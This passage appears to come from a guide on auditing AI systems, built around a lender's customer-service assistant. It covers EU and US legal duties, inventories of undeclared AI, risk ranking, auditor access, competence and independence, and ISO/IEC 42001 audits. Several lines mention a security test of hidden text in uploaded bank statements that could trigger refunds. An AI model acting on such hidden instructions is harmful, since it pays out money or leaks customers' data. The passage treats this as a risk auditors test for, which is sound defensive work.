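- tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them or help make them
- inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using such a system in the workplace.

The duty on human oversight requires authority as well as training, which is easy to miss. If a recruiter has completed the training but needs a manager's permission to overrule the tool's ranking, the employer has probably not met this duty.

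Some deployers must also complete a **fundamental rights impact assessment** before first use. Public bodies and private companies that provide public services need one for nearly all stand-alone high-risk systems. Any deployer of a system that scores credit or prices life and health insurance also needs one. The lender would therefore need one for its scoring assistant, but an ordinary private employer would not for its CV tool, even though both systems are high-risk.

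The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it could affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the authority and updates the information when circumstances change. If a data protection impact assessment already covers some of this, the deployer can include or refer to the relevant parts. An auditor should be suspicious if the two documents are identical, because the data protection assessment may barely cover harms such as a lender's system wrongly refusing someone a loan.

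Providers and deployers must both keep the **logs** that a high-risk system generates automatically, as far as they control them, for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. At the assistant's present volume, six months of logs would cover about 1.2 million conversations. Some of these logs may be on the model supplier's servers. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Under the 2026 amendment, companies can be fined for breaking this rule. The lender should settle access to logs in that agreement before it launches the scoring assistant.

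The provider must carry out **post-market monitoring**, which means following a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that it still meets the requirements. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for this plan by 2 September 2027. That deadline is only three months before the duties start, so providers should probably draft their plans without waiting for the guidance.

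Providers must also report **serious incidents** to the authority in the country where they occurred. These include death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A scoring assistant that unlawfully rejected applicants because of their ethnic origin would qualify, but a mistaken 50-euro refund would not. Reports are generally due within 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, or within ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers an incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the authority.

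For banks and other companies under EU financial-services rules, complying with the rules on internal governance counts as meeting the deployer's monitoring duty and most of the provider's duty to have a quality management system. They must still meet the duties on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting separately. The lender should check whether the financial-services rules apply to it, because "consumer lender" covers several kinds of company.

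### State and sector rules in the United States

The United States has no general federal law like the AI Act, so a company has to check the laws for each state and sector. Colorado's SB 24-205, from 2024, came closest to the European approach. As passed, it required many deployers of systems that influence important decisions, including those on loans and jobs, to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. It also gave legal credit for following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. Summaries of the original version are still common, so a lender with customers in Colorado should take its criteria from the statute in force on the audit date.

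Texas also gives credit for following NIST, but more narrowly. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since January 2026. It gives a company a defence if the company discovers its own violation, for instance through testing or an internal review, and otherwise substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or a similar framework. The defence does not oblige the lender to commission an audit, but it is a good reason to keep dated test results.

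Federal pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law, could remove some of these duties. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies should keep treating each law as binding unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

Older laws can matter more to a lender than any AI law. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit has to give the specific reasons, at least on request. This would apply to refusals based on the scoring assistant, and "the model gave a low score" would not be a specific reason. Banks also have to consider their supervisors' guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the best-known version, SR 11-7, in 2011. It called for an inventory of models,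 validation by people independent of the developers, and continued monitoring. Supervisors can revise such guidance without new legislation, so an auditor should ask the bank which version its supervisor applies and whether it covers language models. A partner bank may also impose these expectations by contract on a lender that is not a bank.

Cities can add their own rules. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires a bias audit of some hiring tools.

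### Laws aimed at frontier developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and are not general audit laws. SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's law goes further by requiring independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

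None of the three laws requires an ordinary deployer to audit its system, publish a safety framework or file incident reports. The lender does not become subject to these laws by renting a frontier model, writing instructions for it or connecting it to a refund tool.

These laws may well cover the lender's model supplier, and the lender's auditor can get background on the model from whatever the supplier publishes. She should not treat an Illinois audit of the supplier as a substitute for testing the assistant.

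## Setting the scope and securing access

Once the lender knows which requirements apply, the auditor has to decide which systems to examine and what she needs to see. She starts with the lender's register of AI systems. The register is probably incomplete if the lender compiled it by asking each department which systems it uses, as New York's city and state governments did.

### What self-reporting missed in New York

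A 2023 audit by Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, examined New York City's handling of AI from January 2019 to November 2022. It looked closely at four agencies, responsible for child welfare, policing, schools and buildings. According to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023), the Department of Education had not declared a tool that writes personalised lesson plans. In 2020, agencies declared 23 tools to the city, which published only 16 of them. The Department of Buildings said it used no AI itself, but it let approved facade inspectors use AI and had no record of their tools.

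DiNapoli's follow-up, published on August 27, 2026, measured progress up to April. His auditors found that the city had "partially implemented" all three of the 2023 recommendations, as Smart Cities Dive reported. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun developing a risk-assessment process. It still had no complete inventory, no requirements for approving AI tools and no procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias. Agencies still reported their own tools, and risk assessments were partly voluntary, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026).

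The city replied that it was reviewing the recommendations, and pointed to the record number of tools in its latest annual report. That report, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), lists 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 55 a year earlier. The increase doesn't answer the auditors' criticism, because the count would rise whether agencies were using more AI or declaring more of what they already had. Another 39 agencies, including the Department of Buildings, took part but declared no tools. An agency that declares none may have none or may not have looked, and the city can't easily tell which. As of a 2024 council hearing, its technology office had no way to independently verify every submission, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024).

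DiNapoli's 2025 audit of New York state government covered January 2019 to November 2024 and four agencies, responsible for older people, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* reports that the state had no AI inventory, that its eight-page policy lacked detailed guidance, and that none of the four agencies periodically checked its AI for accuracy and bias. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial recognition software from AI oversight, although the state's technology office disagreed. Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) quotes DiNapoli's main complaint, that the policy let agencies decide for themselves what counts as responsible use. The technology office replied that its new chief AI officer was already building a governance framework and providing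 more training.

New York State published its first AI inventory in December 2025. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies declared any programs, for a total of 19, according to *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026). The inventory omitted the facial recognition software that the auditors had singled out eight months earlier. State contract records showed that two agencies used Dataminr, an AI service that monitors threats, but only one had declared it.

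Some of these gaps come from definitions. New York City counts a tool only if it analyses data with AI or similar methods, helps make decisions, and materially affects the public through those decisions. Under a similar rule, the lender's complaints team could in good faith leave out its tool for summarising calls, because a summary is arguably not a decision. The state's inventory also left out purely internal tools.

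Federal auditors have found similar problems. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the tax authority's inventory omitted several AI tools and that over a quarter of the entries left out the expected benefit. FedManager's *USDA AI Oversight Lags as Watchdog Warns of Cybersecurity Gaps* quotes the Agriculture Department's inspector general as warning that self-reporting "can create a false sense of security".

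### Finding undeclared systems

The auditor can compare the register with invoices, sign-in lists and network logs, as she did for Govern 1.6, but no single record is enough. At the Agriculture Department, 73 of 82 known AI uses had no authorisation to operate and were missing from the cybersecurity records, according to ExecutiveGov. She therefore needs several sources, each with its own gaps:

- **Contracts and invoices** show what the lender pays for. They miss free tools, and a contract from 2022 won't mention an AI feature that the vendor added in 2025.
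- **Expense claims** can reveal subscriptions that employees bought with their own cards.
- **Administrator settings** show which AI features are on inside the lender's customer database, phone system and office software. The auditor should look at these screens herself, because the person who bought the software may not know about a later update.
- **Network and security records** show which AI websites staff visit. In Ontario, government staff visited 400 such sites between April and August 2025, and Microsoft's security tool rated 244 of them unsafe, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). A list of visits doesn't show what staff typed or uploaded, and it leaves out their personal phones.
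- **Interviews** can uncover habits that leave no record. "Do you use AI?" is a poor question, because people disagree about what AI is. It is better to ask which software drafts, ranks, flags or summarises anything for them.

She should ask the lender's contractors the same questions, or at least check whether their contracts require them to disclose AI. A debt collector working for the lender is in much the same position as New York's facade inspectors.

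### Ranking systems by risk

The auditor can't examine every system in depth, so she ranks them by four things: how serious a mistake would be, how many people it could reach, how much the system does without human approval, and how easily someone could undo the damage. Suppose the lender's fraud-detection model freezes accounts by itself until an employee reviews them:

| System | Consequence | Reach | Autonomy | Reversibility |
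|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer assistant | A wrong refund of up to 50 euros, or a leaked payslip | 200,000 conversations a month | Refunds small fees without approval | The lender may recover money but can't undo a leak |
| Fraud-detection model | A customer can't pay rent | Every account | Freezes accounts without approval | Staff can unfreeze the account, but the rent is late |
| Call summaries | Staff misunderstand a complaint | A few thousand calls a month | Staff read every summary | Staff can replay the recording |

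The assistant and the fraud-detection model both deserve close testing. For the call summaries, comparing a few dozen with their recordings could be enough. Legal risk class is a poor basis for deciding how closely to test each system, since neither the assistant nor the fraud-detection model is on the EU AI Act's high-risk list.

Many organisations score each factor from 1 to 5 and add up the scores, which can hide a severe risk. A system that scores 5 for consequence, 5 for irreversibility and 1 for each of the other two factors gets 12, the same as one that scores 3 for all four. It's safer to put any system that can do serious and irreversible harm in the top group, whatever its total.

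Autonomy is the easiest factor to misjudge. New York City's inventory labels one child-welfare model "informative", which understates its influence. The agency handles about 50,000 investigations a year and can give only about 3,000 an extra quality review. People carry out the reviews, but the agency selects the cases the model ranks highest, so the model largely determines which cases get one. The auditor should therefore ask what happens to the cases a system doesn't flag.

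### Drawing the boundary around the assistant

For each system she examines, the auditor needs a list of its parts, who controls them and what could go wrong in each. For the assistant it might look like this:

| Part | Who controls it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | The supplier | A new version interprets refund requests differently |
| Standing instructions | The lender's engineers | An edit removes the rule on large refunds |
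| Document reader | The lender's engineers | It passes hidden text to the model |
| Fee rules | The lender's pricing team | They are out of date |
| Refund tool and payment software | The lender's payments team | A customer receives the same refund twice |
| Reply filter | The lender's engineers | It lets another customer's details through |
| Handover to staff | The customer-service manager | Staff approve large refunds without reading the conversation |
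| Logs | The lender and the supplier | They don't show which model version replied |

The supplier controls only the model and some of the logs. Suppose an auditor tests the model alone by sending it 1,000 refund requests with the correct fee rules. It proposes the right amount every time, so she concludes that the assistant refunds the right amount. But in the live system, the payment software is sometimes slow to confirm a payment, and the refund tool then sends the request again. A customer who is owed 40 euros gets 80. The model proposed the right amount, and each payment is below the 50-euro cap. If the assistant makes 10,000 refunds a month and this happens once in 500, 20 customers a month get paid twice. Her test couldn't find this because it didn't include the payment software.

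This is one form of the abstraction error that Brundage and colleagues warn about, in which sound parts make an unsafe whole. They describe three others:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. The lender's staff might have their own copy of the assistant, with a refund limit of 500 euros.
- She tests a configuration that customers don't use. The test copy might have a stricter reply filter than the live one.
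- She checks the security of the visible product and overlooks what lies behind it. The chat page might be well protected while every employee can open the folder of uploaded payslips.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that the whole company is the best unit of analysis. This makes sense for frontier developers, which have many unreleased models and internal tools, but it would be excessive for a lender that wants to know whether one assistant works. The lender's auditor can set a narrower boundary as long as she includes everything that can change what a customer receives and states what she left out. She would leave out how the supplier trained the model but include how the model behaves inside the assistant.

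### What each kind of access can establish

**Querying from outside**, often called black-box access, means sending inputs and reading the replies. A single bad reply proves that a failure is possible, but this kind of access can't rule out rarer failures or reveal why the system behaves as it does. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators of frontier models get only black-box access. The lender can give auditors this access to the assistant and, through its customer account with the supplier, to the model. It should first check that the supplier's terms allow simulated attacks and that the supplier won't block the account for sending hundreds of them in an hour.

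**Logs and configuration** show what happened to real customers and whether the auditor tested the version those customers use. She would find the double refunds, for example, by comparing the assistant's log with the payment records. They can't show events that nobody logged. The lender holds most of this evidence, but it should ask the supplier for the exact model version behind each reply, advance notice of changes, and an explanation of any routing, because some services send different requests to different models.

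**Model internals** include the weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training, and the activations, which are the values it computes while producing a reply. Auditors with deep access can also test a version without safety measures to estimate the worst case if those measures fail. A customer of the lender's size is unlikely to get such access from a supplier that keeps its weights private. If the lender ran a model with downloadable weights on its own servers, the auditor could inspect them, but she still might not know what data the developer trained it on. Lacking this access is tolerable for this audit because it would not show whether the lender's refund tool pays twice, and most of the failures in the table arise outside the model.

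**Interviews and governance records** show who makes decisions and on what grounds. New York's police told the Comptroller's auditors that NIST had evaluated their facial recognition tool, but the auditors found no evidence that the police had reviewed the evaluation or decided what accuracy they would accept. Testing the software would not have revealed this. An employee's account of a procedure isn't proof that anyone follows it, so the auditor should check it against the logs. The lender can collect published test results from the supplier and ask for signed answers to specific questions, but it probably can't interview the supplier's engineers.

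### Why suppliers hold back

Suppliers have good reasons to limit access. If a model's weights or training methods leaked, a competitor could gain the benefit of years of work. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Detailed security documents would help an attacker. Training data and logs can contain personal information that privacy law protects, and export controls may limit which foreign nationals can see certain material. Suppliers may also worry about auditors who work for their rivals.

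Brundage and colleagues propose arrangements that other industries already use. Auditors can work on the supplier's premises or on monitored laptops. In company takeovers, buyers examine confidential files in an isolated "clean room", and the people who see the files take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A supplier can also divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Non-disclosure agreements and liability for leaks add a legal deterrent.

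An audit has to protect the auditor's tests as well as the supplier's model, because a supplier that sees the tests can prepare for them. A secure enclave, a sealed-off area of a computer chip, could in principle keep each party's material hidden from the other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software called PySyft, but only on small systems that were not in production.

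A supplier is unlikely to set up a clean room for each customer. Commissioning one independent audit of the model and giving all customers a summary would be more practical. The lender has similar duties towards its own customers, and its auditor may have to read their payslips on the lender's premises or work from copies with the names removed.

### Terms to settle in writing

The auditor and the lender should agree on the following before work starts, and get the supplier's consent where its service is involved:

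- the boundary, with the parts left out, the model version and the dates covered
- the records she may read, the people she may interview and how quickly they must answer her
- which attacks she may attempt, whether she may try them on the live system, and who pays for any refunds she obtains
- test accounts that the assistant's team can't recognise
- where she may store customers' data, when she must delete it and who is liable if it leaks
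- who tells her about changes during the audit, and which changes require a new test
- what she does if she finds an undeclared system, or a fault that is already harming customers
- who can widen or withdraw her access, and which outsider settles disputes
- her right to report what she asked for and did not get.

A refusal to share information can have a legitimate reason. If the supplier won't share its weights because they are trade secrets, the auditor can accept the reason and report the limit on the audit. If the lender's payments team withholds the refund logs without a good reason, she should treat the refusal itself as evidence against the lender, which Brundage and colleagues call an adverse inference.

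## Who is fit to carry out the audit

One auditor could plan the audit of the lender's assistant, but she would struggle to carry it out alone. She would need a security tester's skills to find out whether hidden text in a bank statement can trigger a refund, statistics to decide how many conversations to read to estimate a failure rate reliably, and some knowledge of machine learning to explain why the same question gets different replies. She would also need to know which consumer-credit rules apply, and to recognise a wrong answer about late fees even when it sounds right. Finally, she would have to turn the results into findings that another auditor could check, which few engineers or lawyers have learned to do.

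An experienced IT auditor can do part of the job, such as checking who may change the refund cap and who approved the last change. The rest requires specialist skills and usually a team. ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, notes that the necessary competencies are "potentially not present in one natural person" (ISO, 2025).

### A team for the lender's assistant

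Five roles would cover the assistant:

| Role | Main work | Judgement this person owns |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | Plans the audit, examines records, writes the report | Whether the evidence is sufficient, and the overall conclusion |
| Security tester | Attacks the assistant through the chat and uploaded documents | Whether an attack worked, and how easily a customer could repeat it |
| Evaluation specialist | Designs samples and repeated tests | How often a failure occurs, and how uncertain that estimate is |
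| Lending specialist | Reads replies and complaints | Whether a reply is right, and what a wrong one costs the customer |
| Lawyer | Reads the criteria, the contracts and the serious findings | Which duties apply, and whether a fault may breach one |

Three people could fill these roles, because some security testers know machine learning well and the lawyer has only a few days' work. The lending specialist could be a retired complaints handler, but shouldn't come from the assistant's team.

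A single finding can need most of the audit team. Suppose the evaluation specialist samples 400 replies about late fees and flags 12 that don't match the fee table. The lending specialist sees that nine of them were correct because the customers had a grace period after a bank holiday. The other three wrongly told customers they owed nothing. Without the lending specialist, the report would have overstated the error rate fourfold. The lawyer then considers whether the lender can still charge those three customers, and the lead auditor decides whether three wrong replies in 400 breach the criterion.

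The lead auditor makes the final decision on the conclusion, but she shouldn't overrule a specialist without disclosing the disagreement. If the security tester considers an attack easy and the lead auditor finds it far-fetched, the report should give both views.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 asks of auditors

ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to supplement ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general rules for bodies that certify management systems. An auditor the lender hires for a voluntary audit of the assistant doesn't have to follow either standard, but the lender can take criteria from both when it compares bids.

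Under ISO's rules, each auditor on a certification team needs:

- professional education or training equivalent to a university education
- four or more years of full-time work in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work related to AI
- at least 24 hours of training that includes audits of AI management systems
- supervised experience from the last five years, amounting to at least ten audit days or three management system audits.

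Each member of the audit team must know ISO/IEC 42001, basic AI terminology and the risks of the client's sector. The team also needs deeper technical knowledge, but no single member has to have all of it. The team must be able to trace signs of a harmful incident back to the part of the management system that failed. For example, if an AI assistant showed one customer another customer's payslip, the team should be able to find out whether the cause was a missing access review or an untested change.

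One year of AI experience is a fairly low requirement, and the wording is loose enough that a year of writing AI policies might count as much as a year of testing models. The rules for team leaders also have a gap. A leader normally needs experience from audits under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, that person's three audits can be of information security management systems instead. On a plain reading, this exception lasts until the end of 2027. Someone leading an ISO/IEC 42001 audit today may therefore have gained all their earlier audit experience in information security, and the lender should ask whether that is the case.

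The people who review the audit report must meet the same experience requirements as the auditors, which makes them more likely to catch the auditors' technical mistakes. The person who formally grants the certificate can know less about AI, as long as someone else did the review.

Before the audit, the certification body must also ask the client to identify any information that the client can't show the auditors. If the auditors can't do an adequate job without that information, the audit has to wait. A voluntary auditor would benefit from following the same rule, because even a highly qualified team can't find double refunds without access to the relevant logs.

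### What an examination can show

Individuals can earn credentials in AI auditing. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) credential in May 2025. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, the exam is 33% AI governance and risk, 46% AI operations, and 21% auditing tools and techniques.

Candidates for ISACA's AAIA certification must already hold a qualifying credential. According to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*, any active Certified Information Systems Auditor qualifies. Holders of eight other credentials, mostly for accountants, also qualify if they work in IT audit or IT advice. The list has grown since the launch, when ISACA named only three. After passing the exam, a candidate has five years to apply for certification and pays a US$50 fee. AAIA holders agree to a code of ethics and complete ten hours of AI training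 a year.

According to the training company Global Knowledge's *AAIA Exam ISACA Cerification*, the exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours, which leaves 100 seconds per question. ISACA's preparation course takes about 11 hours. A test like this can show that someone knows what drift is, which records to request and what a sound approval process looks like, but not that they would think to test a system by putting white type in a bank statement.

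Of the 23 tasks that ISACA tests, 21 begin with "Evaluate", and many concern the organisation's policies and programmes. The task closest to attacking a system is evaluating how the organisation manages threats and vulnerabilities. The credential is therefore reasonable evidence that someone can lead an audit, but weak evidence that they can test a system's security. It also wouldn't satisfy ISO/IEC 42006 by itself, because a candidate can qualify through IT audit without having worked on an AI system.

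Other sellers offer quicker routes. GSDC's *ISO 42001 Auditor Roadmap*, a brochure from a training organisation, sets out five stages to becoming a recognised auditor, each "achievable in weeks, not years". That may be long enough to complete a course, but not to gain four years of work experience.

Watching someone work is better evidence of competence. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a competent evaluator to observe a new auditor conducting an audit, and certification bodies to repeat such observations periodically. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the checklist that India's accreditation board uses for certification bodies, includes both requirements. The lender could do something similar on a small scale by planting three faults in a copy of the assistant, giving each candidate half a day with it, and seeing how many faults they find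 and how well they explain them.

### How many qualified people there are

Good figures on auditors are scarce. When ISO/IEC 42006 came out, BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, described a shortage of qualified auditors and warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Hundreds of UK firms offered AI assurance, and many were AI developers. BSI sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it has a commercial reason to distinguish accredited auditors from others. But its concern about developers is fair, because a firm that builds AI assistants may hesitate to fail one that resembles its own.

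Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff to evaluate the safety of the most capable models. The two non-profits they count are METR, with roughly 21 to 50 people, and Apollo Research, with 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff.

The lender can't tell from these numbers how many people could audit its assistant. The pool is probably larger, because testing a chat assistant doesn't require the expertise in biological weapons or deceptive models that some frontier evaluators have. The lender can't rely on the number of AAIA holders either, since the credential doesn't require experience with AI systems.

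### How a client can influence its auditor

A skilled auditor can still write a lenient report. The lender chooses and pays her, and even if her fee doesn't depend on her findings, she may want the contract again next year. Auditors of frontier models also worry that a developer that dislikes their report could refuse them access to its next model.

The lender might also buy advice from her firm. If her colleagues wrote the procedure for approving large refunds, she would be auditing her own firm's work, and the advice might earn the firm more than the audit. The lender can also keep the report secret or quote only its most favorable sentence. In frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues found that developers and assessors usually negotiate confidential contracts, and that the public sometimes doesn't learn who the assessor was.

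The clearest recent warning about where this can lead comes from security audits. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI agents to get companies through security compliance in days. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that it had over 1,000 customers by January 2026. Many of them need a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion of a company's security controls. *Delve*, by an anonymous accuser called deepdelver (2026), alleges that the company faked evidence and wrote conclusions for audit firms, which then rubber-stamped them. According to the accusation, as reported in Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, and all 259 reports covering a period of operation stated that no security incident had occurred.

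According to Inc., Delve replied that its templates are only starting points and that some overlap between reports is normal. In April, The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Y Combinator, the accelerator that backed Delve, had quietly dropped it.

These are allegations, and some are stronger than others. If each of the 259 companies had a 99% chance of going a period without incidents, there would be about a 7% chance that all of them did. At 95% each, that chance falls to about two in a million. Templates could explain why companies describe their controls in the same words. The most serious allegation is that an auditor's conclusion existed before the client had described its business, which templates couldn't explain.

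The lender relies on reports like these when it rents a model. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may bear the liability themselves. Before accepting a supplier's report, the lender should look up the firm that signed it and ask who chose that firm and which tests it carried out itself.

### Remedies for conflicts of interest

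ISO/IEC 42006 already prohibits certification bodies from advising a certification client on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It also prohibits them from performing the client's internal audits, even if these are called "inspections" or "assessments". They may teach public courses with generic content. During an audit, they may point out room for improvement but can't recommend a specific solution.

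The general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 add a waiting period. According to NABCB's checklist, the usual safeguard is for a body to wait at least two years before certifying a management system it has internally audited. The same wait applies to an individual auditor who has advised the client, so a consultant who helps the lender with its AI policies until March 2027 shouldn't take part in its certification audit before March 2029. Certification bodies also can't suggest that hiring a particular consultancy would make certification faster or cheaper. This rule is relevant if a seller offers the lender consultancy and certification as a package.

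These rules address advice more than fees, since a certification client still pays its own certification body. Brundage and colleagues propose several further remedies for frontier audits, which also suit smaller audits.

Auditors would declare their financial and advisory ties, ideally in a public register. The lead auditor would hold no shares directly in the audited company, and other team members would disclose any they hold. Audit firms would also avoid depending on one client. Other industries often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. If the lender paid 40,000 euros to a small firm with 250,000 euros in annual fees, that would be 16% of the firm's fees, above both limits. Frontier AI may need a higher limit because there are so few companies to audit.

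A cooling-off period would require people to wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits, in either direction. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, a former employee could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such tie. Because the former employee could still control the audit in practice, lead auditors would sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

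If every audit contract had the same terms on access, independence and reporting, a company would gain less by looking for a friendly auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum, which several evaluation organisations formed in December 2025, has published a first standard for such terms, AEF-1. It bans payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

**Other sources of payment.** An insurer, a regulator's fund, an industry levy or the business customers who rely on the audit could pay for it instead. Brundage and colleagues find insurers and regulators especially promising, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about the losses it covers. If a policy covers fraudulent refunds but not overpayments by customers to whom the assistant quoted an old fee, the insurer's auditor might spend little time on the overpayments.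 Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress on this by the end of 2026.

For the lender, the most practical option is probably to let someone else limit the choice of auditor. A partner bank could name three acceptable firms and require the lender to hire one of them for three years, with no right to dismiss it over an unwelcome finding.

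Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and with endorsements for specialties such as information security. They also want an "auditor of auditors" above the programme, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body would be a non-profit that sets standards, inspects audits, and can fine auditors or revoke their credentials. Its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments would appoint members.

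Accreditation boards such as NABCB already provide some oversight of certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 by checking whether they follow the rules. In NABCB's checklist, the body must name the document in which it addresses each clause. This can show that the body has a procedure for observing its auditors, but not that a particular audit was done well. Brundage and colleagues suggest several inspection methods, including having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This is expensive, but it is the check most likely to expose a conclusion written in advance.

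### Cost, scarcity and delay

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that auditing a frontier company costs 300,000 to 600,000 US dollars per engagement at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, a million or more at the next, and several million a year at the highest two. A lender's audit should cost far less, since it covers one product and leaves out the model's training. But even 300,000 dollars would cover several thousand wrongful 50-euro refunds, so a lender that worried only about refunds would be foolish to spend that much, though the risk of leaking payslips is a better reason to spend more.

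A shortage of experts makes it harder to keep audits independent. Many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier companies, and excluding all of them might leave too few people to do the work. Liability could reduce the number of available auditors further, because an audit firm is usually much smaller than the developer it examines and may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but they warn against arrangements in which neither the developer nor the auditor is held responsible for harm.

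If lawmakers require audits before there are enough good auditors, firms will be tempted to cut corners to meet the demand. Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028. But an oversight body with legal powers could take years to set up, and systems remain in use in the meantime. If the lender waited three months for an ideal team, its assistant would handle another 600,000 conversations. The lender would do better to have two competent people carry out a narrower audit now and state plainly what they didn't test.

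### Internal and outside auditors

The lender's internal auditor has advantages that an outsider can't easily get. She can read the refund logs every month and talk to the engineers informally, and she'll notice when somebody connects a new tool. A company that wants ISO/IEC 42001 certification has to have internal audits anyway. *ISO 42001 for Internal Auditors*, a guide from the software vendor DSG.AI, says this work is new to most internal audit teams and warns that a cybersecurity approach will miss AI risks.

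Independence is harder for an internal auditor. If a lender's auditor reports to the head of customer service, who launched the AI assistant she is auditing, a critical report may hurt her at her next salary review. Reporting to the board helps, but she still works for the lender. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit on its own too dependent to give outsiders credible assurance. That lack of independence matters a great deal if a partner bank wants to know whether its customers' payslips are safe, but less if the lender only wants to find and fix faults.

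The lender can use both an internal and an outside auditor without paying for all the work twice. If the internal auditor has checked 200 refunds, the outside auditor could choose 20 herself and recheck them from the original payment records. If the internal auditor had got ten of the 200 wrong, this would reveal at least one mistake about two times in three. Greater certainty would require rechecking more refunds. The outside auditor should run the attacks on the assistant herself, without telling the internal auditor which test accounts she uses.

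## Auditing the organisation's controls

With a team in place, the auditor can examine how the lender runs its assistant. The usual criteria are in ISO/IEC 42001, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces word for word. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved the same text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), as a European standard. That approval alone doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

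The main clauses require every organisation that wants a certificate to assess its risks, monitor its performance, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Annex A adds 38 controls, and the organisation selects the ones it needs.

### Agreeing the scope

The lender writes its own scope statement. A useful one might read "operation and monitoring of the customer service assistant, including its document reader, refund tool and handover to staff". If it read "activities of the AI engineering team", the auditors might never meet the customer service staff who approve doubtful refunds. The auditors can object to such a scope because they must conclude in their report whether it is appropriate. This rule comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, as summarised in *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a presentation from the accreditation body IAS. The lender must also disclose any outsourced processes that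 affect conformity, such as the rented model, and name any consultant who helped build the management system.

Ireland's national standards body, NSAI, bases the length of an audit on the number of employees involved in the AI life cycle, then adjusts it for complexity, sensitive uses and outside suppliers. The lender may have only six such employees for an assistant that handles 200,000 conversations a month, so it should ask how much time the adjustments add. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, says stage 1 typically takes one to two days and stage 2 one to three weeks.

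### Stage 1: reading the documents

In stage 1 the auditors find out whether the lender is ready for the full audit. They read its policies and plans, and check that internal audits and management reviews are taking place. Any concern they raise can become a nonconformity in stage 2 if the lender ignores it. Most of the reading covers four connected pieces of work.

**The AI risk assessment** identifies what could go wrong and estimates how likely it is and how it would affect the lender, individuals and society. The lender must first decide which risks it considers acceptable. The assessment method must also give consistent results when repeated. An auditor can test this by asking two employees to rate the same risk separately. If one rates the risk of hidden text in a bank statement 2 out of 5 and the other rates it 5, the method needs to be made more consistent.

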